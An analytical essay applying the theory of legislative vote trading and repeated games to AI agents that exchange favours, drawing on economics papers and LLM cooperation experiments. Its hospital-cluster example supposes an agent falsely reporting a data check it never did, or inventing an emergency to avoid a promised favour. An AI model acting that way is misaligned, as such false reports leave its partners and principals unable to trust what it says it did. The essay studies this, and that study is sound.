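# Can reputation enforce exchanged favours among AI agents, as it is said to enforce vote trades in legislatures?

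## How legislators trade votes on a promise

Logrolling, or vote trading, is the exchange of support on one issue for support on another. A member who wants a harbour dredged votes for a colleague's railway, and the colleague votes for the harbour. They may agree to this openly or leave it understood. Often the votes are weeks or years apart, so one member has to vote first in return for an IOU, a promise of a later favour. No court will enforce that promise. The usual explanation for why legislators keep such promises anyway is that nobody will trade again with a member who has a reputation for breaking them.

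The reputation explanation should apply to any group whose members swap favours over time without contracts, and AI agents may be such a group. An AI agent is an AI system, usually a language model with tools, that pursues a task over many steps for a person or firm. Agents working for different owners can do each other favours much as legislators do, but they differ from legislators in ways that affect reputation. One agent often cannot check what another did later, and an agent's identity, memory and record may be missing or fake. How much of the legislators' arrangement would work for agents depends on what exactly that arrangement is, and the classic writing on logrolling is vaguer about this than one might expect.

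### Why a vote is worth trading

Majority rule counts votes without weighing how much each voter cares. In *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) imagine 100 voters, of whom 51 would gain $100 each from a measure and 49 would lose $100 each. The measure passes, and the total gain of $5,100 exceeds the total loss of $4,900. If each opponent would instead lose $300, the measure would still pass 51 to 49, although the total loss would be $14,700.

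Opponents who care that much have a reason to win over a few of the majority, and in a legislature they can do so by offering their votes on other issues. The book's chapter on majority rule, *Simple Majority Voting*, gives the example of a proposal to deny Southern Democrats free radio time. The proposal might pass in a national referendum, but Congress would never pass it, because the minority's allies would promise support on other measures to anyone who helped to kill it. Trading changes the result only where the minority cares more than the majority, and by enough to justify the votes it gives in return. It also requires a series of issues, since a voter has nothing to offer in exchange when there is only one.

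A small example shows both the gain from trading votes and the difficulty of doing so. Archer and Boyd sit on a council of nine. Archer wants a harbour bill and Boyd wants a railway bill. On each bill, three of the other seven members are in favour and four are against, so it passes only if Archer and Boyd both vote for it. The numbers below show how much each bill is worth to Archer and to Boyd, where zero is the value of having no bill.

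| | Harbour bill passes | Railway bill passes | Both pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archer | +10 | −3 | +7 |
| Boyd | −3 | +10 | +7 |

If each member votes on the merits, both bills fail and both members get nothing. If they trade, each ends with 7. Both gain because each bill helps its supporter more than it hurts its opponent. If each bill were worth 5 to its supporter and −5 to its opponent, the trade would leave both members at zero.

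Suppose the votes are now a month apart. In March Boyd votes for the harbour, which leaves Archer at +10 and Boyd at −3. When the railway comes up in April, Archer finishes with 7 if she keeps her word and 10 if she votes no. A breach (a failure to deliver the promised favour when it falls due) therefore gains her 3 and leaves Boyd 10 worse off. Boyd can see this in March. If he thinks she will deliver with probability *p*, the trade is worth 10*p* − 3 to him, and he should refuse unless *p* is above 30 per cent. If he refuses, they both miss out on the 7 they could have had. Whether Archer's promise deserves that much confidence depends on how much she values the 3 points compared with any later trades she would lose by breaking it.

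### The township of 100 farmers

In *Simple Majority Voting*, Buchanan and Tullock work out what happens when everybody trades like this. They describe a township of 100 farmers with similar farms. The farmers can reach the state highways only by local roads, which the township maintains, and four or five farmers depend on each road. Anyone may propose repairing a particular road, and if a simple majority agrees, all 100 pay for it through the property tax.

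Without trading, every repair fails, because some 95 farmers would be paying for a road they do not use. Each farmer therefore makes bilateral agreements with enough farmers on other roads to get 51 votes for his own repair, and promises his vote for their repairs in return. The resulting majorities overlap but have different members. For example, the farmers on Road A may trade votes with those on roads B to M, while those on Road M get their majority from Road A and roads N to Z.

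Buchanan and Tullock conclude that a fixed party of 51 farmers, which repaired only its own roads while taxing the other 49 as well, would not last. The 49 need only two deserters to form a new majority, and they can attract them by promising especially good roads. The new majority can be broken up in the same way. Since no group of 51 can count on staying together, the farmers continue to trade votes in separate bargains, with promises falling due at different times as different roads wear out.

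This web of bargains produces too much road repair. When a farmer weighs his own bargain, he counts his share of the tax for the roads he has agreed to support, but not what the 49 farmers outside the bargain will pay towards his road. He in turn has to pay for repairs agreed in other farmers' bargains, even though he votes against them. As a result, every road is kept in better condition, and at greater expense, than the farmers living along it would think worth the money.

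*The Vote Motive* (Tullock 1976), a short introduction for general readers, gives a simple example. Nine voters face a set of bills, each of which costs every voter £1 in tax and benefits only one of them. To pass his own bill, a voter needs four other votes, which he gets by supporting four other bills, so the deal costs him £5. He will not make the deal if his bill is worth £2 to him. He will if it is worth £15, which is more than the £9 the bill costs all nine voters together. But he will also make the deal if his bill is worth £7, because he still gains £2, even though the bill costs the group £9.

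To extend Tullock's figures, suppose that each of the nine voters has a bill worth £7 to him. They sit round a table, and each trades votes with the two people on his left and the two on his right. Every bill gets five votes and passes. Each voter has made four trades that look profitable, and everyone has kept every promise. But each pays £9 in tax for a benefit of £7, which leaves him £2 worse off than if nobody had traded.

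There is a limit to this waste. Buchanan and Tullock calculate that when general taxes fund a project and nobody can pay others money to drop it, the project must be at least slightly more than half as productive as the private spending it replaces, because just over half of the voters must find it worthwhile. Logrolling also does good, since without it the township would have had no repairs at all. But part of the cost falls on people outside the bargain. A device that makes promises more reliable therefore benefits those who trade but may harm others, and the same risk may arise if one is built for AI agents.

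### The missing penalty

According to *Simple Majority Voting*, this kind of trading is common wherever a reasonably small number of people vote openly on one measure after another. Representative assemblies and very small units of direct democracy fit that description. Their members can easily arrange exchanges and observe them.

Buchanan and Tullock contrast legislatures with referendums. A voter in a referendum does not know when there will be another, and he and his acquaintances are too small a part of the electorate for a deal to be worth the effort. Because the ballot is secret, no outside observer can tell whether people kept their commitments.

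Buchanan and Tullock use these conditions to explain where vote trading flourishes. Read as a theory of enforcement, the conditions mean that members are few enough to know one another, voting is open enough to expose a cheat, and the sequence of votes is long enough to punish him. The first two parts of that reading are close to the text, but the punishment is missing. In their chapters on how voting rules work, Buchanan and Tullock do not say what happens to a member who takes a favour and fails to return it.

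In a chapter that recasts majority voting as a game, Buchanan and Tullock describe a township that receives outside money for its roads in successive periods. A farmer may secure all of one period's money for his own road by promising to support other farmers' proposals later, and Buchanan and Tullock treat these promises as having economic value when he makes them. This arrangement helps if one complete repair is worth more than two half-finished ones. It also spreads the repairs around, whereas a single vote on all the roads together would leave a minority with nothing. But a promise of later support has value today only to someone who expects it to be kept. Archer's promise was worth 10*p* to Boyd in March, and nothing in the road model determines *p*.

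The same chapter describes a different kind of restraint on disloyalty. A member of a winning coalition who demands more than his share knows that outsiders are ready to replace him, and one who considers leaving for a better offer may realize that others could desert him in turn before the group acts. These threats end once the vote is over, so they don't help Boyd, who has already voted.

*Simple Majority Voting* argues against an idea similar to the reputational account, that no farmer would start voting selfishly because he would foresee the rest following his example until nearly everyone was worse off. It replies that people plainly do not behave this way, and that whoever moves first makes short-run gains. This reply does not rule out exclusion, in which others refuse to trade with an agent known to have broken a promise, because exclusion penalises the agent who broke the promise,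 while the penalty in the farmers' case falls on the whole township. Still, it would be odd to credit the theory that people behave well because they fear the consequences to writers who reject such a similar idea.

Tullock's later account does not supply the penalty either. His main example is the American interstate highway system, which he at first describes as though Congress had settled the routes by open trading. Pennsylvania's delegation wins a majority for its own highways by promising to vote for highways in Illinois, Texas and New York. Illinois, having been promised Pennsylvania's vote, then seeks others. A state in danger of being left out can offer better terms, by asking for fewer miles of road or adding its vote on some unrelated matter. Tullock also tells of a British member of Parliament who denied that logrolling went on in Britain, then soon afterwards explained in a public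 speech that he sat through committees and voted on things he did not care about so that the people who did care would come to his. Pennsylvania has made a promise it could break, but the member and his colleagues may have only an expectation, and it would be hard to say exactly when somebody had failed to meet it. Tullock does not say what happens if Pennsylvania fails to vote for Illinois's highways, or if the member's colleagues stay away.

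In *Political Capitalism* (2018), excerpted on the blog Cafe Hayek, the economist Randall Holcombe writes that votes are a currency in the legislature, and that the members are few enough to keep track of who owes whom and make sure that favours are returned. Those who renege are shut out of future political exchange, which makes them ineffective. This is reputational enforcement, in which members keep their promises because a known breach would lose them future exchanges.

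The claim that reputation enforces vote trades is still an assertion, and there are reasons to doubt that real legislatures rely on reputation alone. For reputation to work, colleagues have to see the broken promise, connect it with someone they will meet again, remember it, and refuse that person's next offer even when the offer would suit them. The offender also has to expect enough future trades for losing them to hurt. A legislature with recorded votes, a few hundred members who know each other, and long careers provides much of this without anyone having designed it to.

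The list does not include a conscience. Holcombe adds that political bargaining favours unprincipled politicians over principled ones, presumably because the unprincipled will trade more of their votes. On his account, if such politicians return favours, they do so because defaulting would ruin them. Much of the theory's appeal when applied to AI agents is that it seems to let us predict whether an agent will keep a promise without first settling whether it has scruples.

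### AI agents that owe favours

An AI agent runs on a model, which is a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and together they determine the model's output for a given input. Each run of the weights on a computer is an instance, and a company can run thousands of instances of the same weights at once. An instance works from its context, which is the instructions, messages and tool results that the model processes before it produces its next step. The context normally disappears when the run ends, so the software around the model has to save anything worth keeping in a stored memory, such as a file or a database, which a later instance can read. The principal is the person or organisation for whom the agent acts. The principal sets the goal and can often replace the model, wipe the memory or rename the agent. In a legislature, the same member makes a promise,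 remembers it and later casts the vote, but with an agent three different things can fill those roles.

Agents could nonetheless make the same bargain as Archer and Boyd. Suppose a hospital and a university laboratory share a computing cluster, and each has an agent that manages its weekly allowance of processor time. On Monday the hospital's agent needs 200 more hours to finish a forecast of admissions. The laboratory's agent gives up 200 of its own, and the hospital's agent promises in return to check the laboratory's survey data for errors on Friday. Suppose each favour is worth 10 to the side that receives it and uses resources worth 3 to the side that gives it. On Friday the hospital already has its forecast, and the data check would only use up time that its agent could spend on the hospital's own work.

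The laboratory is in one respect worse off than Boyd, who could watch Archer vote. The hospital's agent can report that the data contain no errors whether or not it has checked them, and the laboratory might have to repeat the check to find out. Even if the laboratory discovers that nobody checked, Holcombe's penalty requires the other users of the cluster to hear of it, to believe the laboratory's agent rather than the hospital's, and to recognise the defaulter when it next asks for hours, perhaps with a different model and an empty memory.

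## When keeping a promise pays

Whether the hospital's agent should check the laboratory's data on Friday depends on what it would lose by not checking. According to Holcombe, it would lose every later favour from the other users of the cluster. Simple arithmetic shows how large and how likely that loss must be to make checking worthwhile.

Suppose that a group of agents exchange favours in rounds. In any round an agent is either a giver, which pays a cost *c*, or a receiver, which gains a benefit *b*, and it changes roles every round. Since *b* is greater than *c*, everyone who stays in the group gains over time. An agent's IOU falls due when it becomes the giver. The discount factor *g* is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a payoff one round later counts against the same payoff now. If other agents learn of a breach and act on it, they exclude the breaker for good, and it earns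 0 from then on. Let *p* be the chance that a breach leads to exclusion. (In Boyd's sum, *p* was the chance that Archer would keep her word.)

Economists call a series of exchanges like this a repeated game, and Hortala-Vallve's *Generous Legislators?* models bargaining among legislators as one. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, analyse almost the same game as the one above, as groundwork for an experiment on gossip among language models. In their version no two agents meet twice, so an agent can't repay the one that helped it.

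### The condition

Start with an agent that is next in line to receive. It gains *b* now, pays *c* a round later, gains *b* again a round after that, and so on. Counting each payoff at its discounted value, its prospects are worth

*V* = *b* − *gc* + *g*²*b* − *g*³*c* + …

After two rounds the agent is back where it started, so the rest of the series is worth *g*²*V*. That gives *V* = *b* − *gc* + *g*²*V*, and therefore

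*V* = (*b* − *gc*) / (1 − *g*²).

Now take an agent whose turn it is to give. If it keeps its promise, it pays *c* and is then next in line to receive, which is worth −*c* + *gV*. If it breaks the promise, it pays nothing. With probability *p* the others exclude it and it earns 0, and with probability 1 − *p* it is next in line to receive anyway, so a breach is worth (1 − *p*)*gV*. Keeping the promise pays when −*c* + *gV* is at least (1 − *p*)*gV*, which simplifies to

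*c* ≤ *gpV*.

An agent gains nothing by breaking a promise if what it would give up to do the favour is no more than the discounted value of staying in the group, multiplied by the chance that a breach would lose it its place. It is enough to check a single breach, because if one breach brings no gain, a longer series won't either.

If exclusion is certain, *p* is 1 and the condition becomes *c* ≤ *g*(*b* − *gc*)/(1 − *g*²). Multiplying both sides by 1 − *g*² gives *c* − *g*²*c* ≤ *gb* − *g*²*c*. The *g*²*c* terms cancel, which leaves *g* ≥ *c*/*b*, the same threshold that Zhu and colleagues find. The threshold is this simple because a giver who faces certain exclusion in effect gives up *c* now for a later favour worth *gb*. In the hospital's case *c* is 3 and *b* is 10, so its agent should keep its word if it values the next round's payoff at 30 per cent or more of this round's.

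This is a special case of a general rule given in Wolitzky's survey of the theory, *Cooperation in Large Societies* (2022). Cooperation can last if the immediate gain from a breach is no more than *g*/(1 − *g*) times what the breaker would lose in each later round. This condition does not depend on the number of members, so a group of thousands can enforce favours as easily as a group of ten, provided that everybody sees everything.

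Suppose that *b* is 3 and *c* is 1. For a patient agent, with *g* equal to 0.9, *V* is 2.1/0.19, or about 11.05. It has so much to lose that a chance of exclusion of about 10 per cent is enough to make it keep its promise. For an impatient agent, with *g* equal to 0.5, *V* is only 2.5/0.75, or about 3.33, so the chance of exclusion has to be at least 60 per cent.

### Four links between a breach and exclusion

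As in a legislature, a breach leads to exclusion only if somebody sees it, ties it to a lasting identity, and remembers it or passes it on, and if the agents who know of it then refuse to trade with the breaker. If each of these four conditions has an independent 60 per cent chance of being met, the chance of exclusion, *p*, is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.13. The breaker then has about an 87 per cent chance of escaping exclusion.

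| | Patient agent (*g* = 0.9) | Impatient agent (*g* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of being next to receive (*V*) | 11.05 | 3.33 |
| Lowest *p* at which it keeps its promise | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Each link holds 60% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.13) | Keeps it | Breaks it |
| Each link holds 50% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.06) | Breaks it | Breaks it |

If any link fails completely, *p* is zero and patience does not help. Zhu and colleagues prove this for private monitoring, where only the two parties to an exchange can see what the giver did. The two never meet again and nobody else knows what happened, so every agent does best by always refusing.

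In practice the links are likely to hold or fail together, so multiplying their four averages can give a misleading *p*. Suppose half of all agents trade on a platform that logs everything under verified names, where each link holds 90 per cent of the time. The other half trade by private message, where each link holds 30 per cent of the time. Each link still averages 60 per cent, but *p* is about 0.66 on the platform and less than 0.01 in private. Even the impatient agent therefore keeps its promises on the platform, and even the patient one breaks them in private. An agent that can choose when to default will also pick an occasion when the links are weak, so the *p* it faces then may be far below the average.

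An agent that keeps its promise can also be excluded, because somebody misreports it or confuses it with another. If the chance of this is *e*, honesty is worth less and the condition becomes *c* ≤ *g*(*p* − *e*)*V*. *V* is also lower, because even an honest agent may eventually be excluded. If *e* is 5 per cent, the patient agent needs *p* to be about 0.17 instead of 0.10, and four links at 60 per cent each are no longer enough. Wolitzky makes the general point that people have to be more patient when the signals of what they did are less informative.

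The calculation assumes that the whole group stops dealing with an agent that breaks a promise. If only the cheated partner stops, the others don't need to hear about the breach, but the breaker loses much less. This enforcement relies on direct reciprocity, in which you help a partner because that partner helped you, and it fails when partners seldom meet. *Social Capital and Social Quilts* (Jackson, Rodríguez and Tan, 2012) studies communities where any two people meet too rarely to sustain favours through their own dealings alone. They can still exchange favours if someone who breaks a promise would lose several relationships at once, and in the most robust networks any two people who exchange favours have a friend in common.

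### The last round

So far there has always been a chance of another round. Suppose instead that the cluster will close after round ten and every agent knows it. In round ten, a giver loses nothing by refusing, so it refuses. In round nine, a giver can foresee that nobody will help it in round ten whatever it does, so it loses nothing by being excluded and refuses too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This is called backward induction, and it means that self-interested agents who know which round is last, and who all reason this way, will never exchange a favour, even if every action is public. Archer and Boyd face the shortest version of this problem if they will have nothing more to trade after April.

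People do not usually reason back that far. Most of the experimental evidence comes from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), a survey of such experiments, reports that when players know how many rounds there will be, they often cooperate at first and stop near the end. Steady cooperators can reduce this late drop in cooperation, according to earlier work cited in *SODE* (2026), a study of social dynamics among language-model agents.

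*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that none of the models tested worked backwards from the last round, though one with 32 billion weights cooperated more when the prompt gave a probability of another round than when it gave a fixed number of rounds. The paper notes that larger models have defected in the last round in other tests. In games of known length run by Zhu and colleagues, models built to reason at length before answering mostly refused to give, while some ordinary chat models gave often. If more capable models come closer to the theory, as these results suggest, it would be unwise to count on an agent overlooking its last round.

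When players don't know which round is last, backward induction has no starting point. Models in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) played a prisoner's dilemma that always lasted 15 rounds, but the prompt gave only the current round number. Average cooperation stayed between 0.89 and 0.95 to the end. The paper's first version judged this cooperation by the standard for a game with a known end. The second version corrected that, because cooperating can be rational for a player who thinks another round is likely enough.

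### When the favour costs more than expected

An agent may also break a promise if the favour has become more costly by the time it falls due. Suppose it costs *C* this time and later favours still cost *c*. The future is worth the same, but a breach now saves *C*, so keeping the promise is worthwhile only if *C* is at most *gpV*. If exclusion is certain, the patient agent will bear a cost of up to about 9.9 and the impatient one up to about 1.7. If each of the four links holds 60 per cent of the time, the patient agent's limit falls to about 1.3, so it would default on a data check that took a third longer than expected.

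Keeping every promise would not be ideal either. A sensible group would excuse a member from doing a favour that costs 9.9 and is worth only 3 to the receiver. *A model of informal favor exchange on networks* (Masson, Choi and colleagues, 2018) studies a community with such a rule. Members must do any favour whose cost is below a threshold, and the community excludes anyone who refuses to do so or to take part in the punishment. There is always some threshold at which every participant can expect to gain.

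*Favor Exchange with Private Costs* (Degan, Li and Xie, 2024) shows that a rule like this is harder to run if only the giver knows what the favour would cost. In its experiment, 194 participants exchanged favours in pairs, with an 85 per cent chance of another round each time. A favour was worth 10 to the receiver. It cost the giver either 1 or a higher amount (11 in some sessions, 15 in others), and only the giver knew which. Each pair would have done best by doing favours only when the cost was 1. But self-interested players cannot sustain that, because anyone can refuse a favour when the cost is 1 and pretend that the cost was high.

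One alternative is to do every favour regardless of cost. According to the formula of Degan and colleagues, this is sustainable if *g* is at least 0.76 when the high cost is 11, and at least 0.92 when it is 15. In the experiment *g* was 0.85, so it was sustainable only in the sessions where the high cost was 11, and even there hardly anyone seems to have played that way. Participants did 54 per cent of the low-cost favours and 11 per cent of the high-cost ones. Some seemed to keep count, doing low-cost favours until they were one or two ahead and then stopping until the other player repaid them. This was more common when the screen displayed the balance.

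The hospital's agent could make the same excuse. It might say on Friday that an emergency had taken up all its time, and the laboratory could not easily check whether that was true.

### Why everyone may refuse

Even when *c* is well below *gpV*, agents may never do each other favours. If all the others refuse, a giver loses *c* and gets nothing back, so it does best to refuse as well. Universal refusal is therefore an equilibrium for every value of *g*, meaning that no agent can gain by changing only its own behaviour. Zhu and colleagues note that it remains an equilibrium when agents can gossip publicly about each other. If the condition holds, agents who expect cooperation from one another have reason to continue it, but they may never come to expect it. Wolitzky mentions what other economists have called the "missing choreographer" problem, which is that nobody directs the players to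 the better equilibrium. He suggests that the problem might be worse in large groups, but knows of no work on this for repeated games.

Whether giving the first favour pays depends on how likely the agent thinks the others are to follow the rule of helping and excluding. Call this probability *q*, and suppose that otherwise they always refuse. If the agent gives, it can expect −*c* + *qgV*. If it refuses, it can expect *q*(1 − *p*)*gV*, since a group that follows the rule may fail to exclude it. Giving pays if *c* ≤ *gpqV*, so *q* multiplies *p* like a fifth link. When exclusion of rule-breakers is certain, the patient agent needs to be only 10 per cent confident that the others follow the rule, and the impatient one 60 per cent. When *p* is 0.13, even the patient agent must be about 78 per cent confident.

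Experiments with people suggest that such doubts matter. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers, in which 2,415 participants played many repeated prisoner's dilemmas with an uncertain end. By their seventh game, 49 per cent of players cooperated in the opening round where cooperation could be an equilibrium, compared with 14 per cent where it could not. Theory was therefore a good guide to where cooperation would be rare, but about half the players opened by defecting even where cooperation could be an equilibrium.

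Players cooperated somewhat more, at 56 per cent, in games where cooperating would be worthwhile even if the partner was equally likely to cooperate conditionally or to defect every time. Where cooperation could be an equilibrium but failed this fifty-fifty test, players cooperated about as rarely as people who meet only once. The impatient agent fails a similar test. Its *g* of 0.5 meets the basic condition because it is above *c*/*b*, which is a third, but the agent needs to be 60 per cent confident that its partner will return favours. We should therefore expect little cooperation among such agents. In the experiment by Degan and colleagues, never doing a favour best described between 19 and 52 per cent of play, depending on the version of the game.

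AI agents may find it easier to coordinate, because the operator of a platform could write the same rule into every agent's instructions. Each agent would still have to believe that the others would follow it.

### What the discount factor means for an AI agent

A common interpretation of *g* is the probability that there will be another round. The expected number of rounds is then 1/(1 − *g*), as *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game* (2026) sets out for a repeated bargaining game. That is ten rounds for the patient agent and two for the impatient one. For an AI agent, the probability depends on how long its task lasts, how likely its principal is to replace it, and whether the principal will still want favours from the same group afterwards.

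An agent that a firm starts for a three-day job and then shuts down has a known last round. An agent that runs indefinitely has no known last round, but its *g* still depends on how often it trades. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance each month that the principal will replace it with an agent that inherits nothing. If it exchanges favours weekly, it has about a 95 per cent chance of reaching the next round. If it exchanges them quarterly, the chance is only about 51 per cent, so the same agent would be much less patient.

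Replacing an agent need not shorten the future if the successor takes over its standing and the favours it owed. The hospital will need processor time next year whichever model it is using, so a breach by this week's agent can still lose the hospital later favours. The relevant *g* is then the hospital's, if the agent gives weight to what the hospital will need after the present task, which it may not have been instructed to do. Zhu and colleagues told each model that it was self-interested and far-sighted, and gave it a discount factor, normally 0.99, for weighing later rewards. A principal who tells an agent only to finish today's forecast as cheaply as possible has in effect set *g* close to zero, even if the hospital will depend on the cluster for another decade.

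Conversely, an agent may run for years on behalf of a principal that is about to move to a different cluster. If the agent plans carefully for the principal's benefit, it would then default. And if a principal can bring its agent back under a new name, the principal loses less than *V* from exclusion, because it earns more than 0 afterwards.

It is less clear whether language models respond to the value of *g* in their prompts. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of methods for sustaining cooperation among language models, varied the chance of another round between 0.7 and 0.9 in a prisoner's dilemma and found little effect on how well repetition sustained cooperation. The models' weak response need not be a mistake. In a game like the one above, where *c* is a third of *b*, any value in that range is high enough for cooperation if exclusion is certain. Zhu and colleagues, however, found that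 cooperation generally rose with the discount factor, especially among reasoning models.

People also respond more strongly to the chance of another round as they gain experience. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising that chance from about 0.1 to 0.9 increases cooperation in the opening round by about 13 percentage points in a player's first game, 39 in the seventh and 61 in the fifteenth. An agent that starts each game with an empty context lacks this experience unless its training or stored memory supplies it.

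Agents also cannot see each other's discount factors. *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* (2010) analyses the case where each player knows only its own. A patient player will cooperate only if it thinks it likely enough that the other player is patient, that the other player believes the same about it, and so on. The laboratory's agent does not know whether the hospital plans to replace its agent next week, or whether anyone has told that agent to care about next year. It might therefore refuse the 200 hours on Monday even if both institutions expect to share the cluster for years.

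## Why legislatures do not rely on reputation alone

Weingast and Marshall (1988), in *The Industrial Organization of Congress*, argued that members of the US Congress could not depend on promises of later votes alone, and that the committee system exists partly because such promises fail. If they are right, reputation is not enough even in a legislature, where it ought to work better than almost anywhere else.

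Weingast and Marshall draw on the economic theory of the firm, which covers why companies do some work themselves instead of buying it from others. A common explanation is that contracts are hard to enforce when one side knows something the other does not, or when nobody can foresee everything that might happen before the contract falls due. Weingast and Marshall found both problems in vote trading.

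### What can go wrong with an IOU

Suppose that in March Archer intends to vote for Boyd's railway in April. Her voters may turn against it before then. Only Archer would know how much a yes vote would hurt her with them, so she could say that she would lose her seat whether or not that was true.

The bill may also change, and Archer can then say that she promised to support only the old version. Her objection may be fair, because once Boyd's side is sure of her vote, it has a reason to rewrite the bill to get more for itself and make others pay more.

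A more careful IOU would not help much. If it covered only the bill as it stood in March, it would seldom apply, because most bills change before they pass. Covering every possible change would take hundreds of clauses, and many of them would depend on facts that only one of the two legislators could observe.

A promise can also fail long after both sides have voted as agreed. In Weingast and Marshall's main example, one group of legislators wants dams and bridges, and another wants an agency to regulate an industry in a way that helps that group's voters. Each group votes for the other's bill. Nobody can take away the dams and bridges once they are built, but the regulation helps only while it stays in force. The first group can join with other members in a later session to repeal it. If the second group foresees this, it may turn down a trade that would have left both groups better off.

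Weingast and Marshall accept that repeated dealing gives members a reason to keep their word, and that this may be enough in some settings. But colleagues can exclude a member for breaking a promise only if they know she broke it. When Archer says that her voters would not forgive her, even Boyd cannot tell whether she has broken her promise, because the roll call shows how she voted but not how much the promised vote would have hurt her with her voters.

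Members also leave. Weingast and Marshall put average net turnover in Congress at 10 per cent a term, even in a period when voters re-elected most incumbents. A member who trades once a term and has a 90 per cent chance of returning still has an incentive to keep promises, since his discount factor is about 0.9, the same as the patient agent's in the earlier calculation. Turnover is a bigger problem for a particular IOU, because both parties must still be there when it falls due. If their chances of returning are independent, both will be there one term later about 81 per cent of the time, and two terms later about 66 per cent. A newcomer is also likely to want different things from the member he replaced, since he needed a different group of supporters to win.

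### How committees protect a bargain

The simplest remedy is to put both halves of a trade into one bill. Legislators do this with local projects by collecting them into an "omnibus" bill that passes or fails as a whole, so nobody has to vote first and wait. In the nineteenth century, when there was less legislation, Congress commonly passed much of it together in the short session after an election. But not every bill can come up at the same time, and an omnibus bill cannot stop the dam builders from repealing the regulation five years later.

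Weingast and Marshall argue that committees can enforce vote trades. In their simplified model of Congress, only the committee responsible for a subject can bring bills on it to a vote of the whole chamber. Members keep their committee seats as long as they win re-election and want to stay, and the longest-serving member becomes chair. When a seat becomes vacant, members in effect bid for it, because asking for one committee means giving up the chance of another.

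Under these rules, the members who want the regulation will sit on the committee that controls it. Suppose the dam builders propose a repeal that most of the chamber would vote for. The committee does not send the repeal to the floor, so the regulation survives. Its supporters do not have to trust the dam builders or find a way to punish them.

Members still trade in this system, but they trade influence over whole subjects instead of single votes. A member from a farming district gives up most of her say over housing in exchange for more say over farming.

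Evidence on committee membership fits this account. In 1978, members of the House Armed Services Committee scored 76.8 on an index of support for a strong defence, compared with 59.1 for the rest of the House. In 1970, 31 per cent of applications for federal water and sewage grants succeeded when the local representative sat on the relevant appropriations subcommittee, 28 per cent when he sat on the banking committee that authorised the grants, and 18 per cent when he sat on neither.

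Weingast and Marshall say that this evidence does not directly test their theory against vote trading. Committee seats might go to members who have already gained influence over a subject by trading votes. If so, policy should change when opinion in the whole chamber changes, whereas if committees protect bargains, policy should change when committee membership changes. The case of the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection and competition regulator, points towards committees. Congress halted its more aggressive policies in 1979 and 1980, and a study by Weingast and Moran traced this to the subcommittee that oversaw the agency, where nearly all the members had changed after the 1976 election.

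A committee's veto protects only what a legislature has already enacted, so it cannot make Archer vote for a railway that nobody has built. In the model this matters less than one would expect, because many different proposals could usually win a majority, and the committee can choose its favourite without trading favours for votes. Committees therefore reduce the number of IOUs that members need, but do not enforce them. They also make policy slow to change, since a new majority may have to wait years for seats on the right committee.

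Weingast and Marshall raise the objection that a majority can change the rules, so the dam builders could first abolish the committee's veto and then repeal the regulation. They leave the question open but suggest that the rules may survive because they cover many subjects, so dam builders who abolished the veto over regulation would also lose their own veto over dams.

On this account, rules complement reputation. Members still have reasons to be known as reliable, and the rules cover cases where reputation would fail. Political parties can do a similar job. Around 1900, American parties decided who could stand for a seat, who held powerful positions and whose district received benefits, so they could punish a disloyal member directly. Weingast and Marshall note that parties weakened as committees grew stronger during the twentieth century. They add that a party can have a reputation of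 its own, separate from its members' reputations.

### What recorded votes can show

Legislators seem to trade votes, but researchers have to infer this because nobody records the bargains. Members who vote against their constituents' wishes also have good reason to keep quiet about the trade. *Equilibria and Group Welfare in Vote Trading Systems* (2024) calls collecting real vote-trading data nearly impossible.

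Researchers usually detect vote trading by looking for votes that a member's own interests do not explain. Stratmann (1992), in *The Effects of Logrolling on Congressional Voting*, found signs of trading coalitions on some votes but not others. Stratmann (1995), in *Logrolling in the U.S. Congress*, examined votes on subsidies for cities, labour and farming, and concluded that trading was widespread, that it changed the votes of many Democrats, and that the Democratic party helped its members arrange it. *Log-Rolling and Economic Interests in the Passage of the Smoot-Hawley Tariff* reports that senators with unrelated local interests formed coalitions that raised tariffs on particular goods before the 1930 act passed. *Vote trading on farm legislation in the U.S. House*, which covers 1985 and 1986, reports that tobacco, sugar, peanut and dairy interests traded actively with each other and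 with representatives of the poor, while feed grain growers took no part.

In *Friends in High Places*, Cohen and Malloy looked for personal ties through which senators might trade votes. They examined some 650,000 votes cast by 209 senators between 1989 and 2008 and found that senators who had attended the same university tended to vote alike, after allowing for party and state. The effect was over three times as large when the vote was close and the bill did not affect any industry in the senator's own state. A senator in that position gives up little by voting as a colleague wants, and the vote is valuable to the colleague. Only fellow alumni with a stake in the bill had any influence.

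One of their examples is an energy spending bill that Phil Gramm, a Texas Republican, supported. Zell Miller, a Democrat from Georgia, where the energy industry was small, broke with his party to vote for it. The two had both studied at the University of Georgia. Miller's vote looks like a favour, but the example does not include anything Gramm did in return. Miller may have been returning an earlier favour or hoping for a later one, or he may just have liked Gramm.

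Battaglini, Leone Sciabolazza and Patacchini (2023), in *Logrolling in Congress*, applied a similar method to the House from 2005 to 2015. They compared different votes on the same bill, so they could rule out that former classmates simply shared an opinion of it. Members who traded support in this way did not become better at passing their own legislation, but both those who gave support and those who received it were more likely to gain a leadership post, a seat on a powerful committee or higher office. A reputation for helping colleagues may therefore help a member's career, but the study measures a reward for helping, not a penalty for failing to return a favour.

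Guerrero and Matter (2016), in *Revealing the Anatomy of Vote Trading*, came closest to observing both halves of an exchange. They analysed more than 9 million votes from 40 years of Congress. First they estimated each member's real position from votes with lopsided results, where trading would be pointless. Then they looked at votes decided by a margin of five or fewer and identified members who voted yes when their estimated position predicted no. They counted a possible trade when two members had each cast such a vote for a bill the other sponsored. These pairs were more common than they would be if members departed from their usual positions at random.

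| | Senate | House |
|---|---|---|
| Members with at least one detected trade | 140 (37%) | 538 (31%) |
| Votes traded | 810 | 4,114 |
| Average number of trading partners | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| Average trades per partnership | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Average years between trades | 4.8 | 4.2 |

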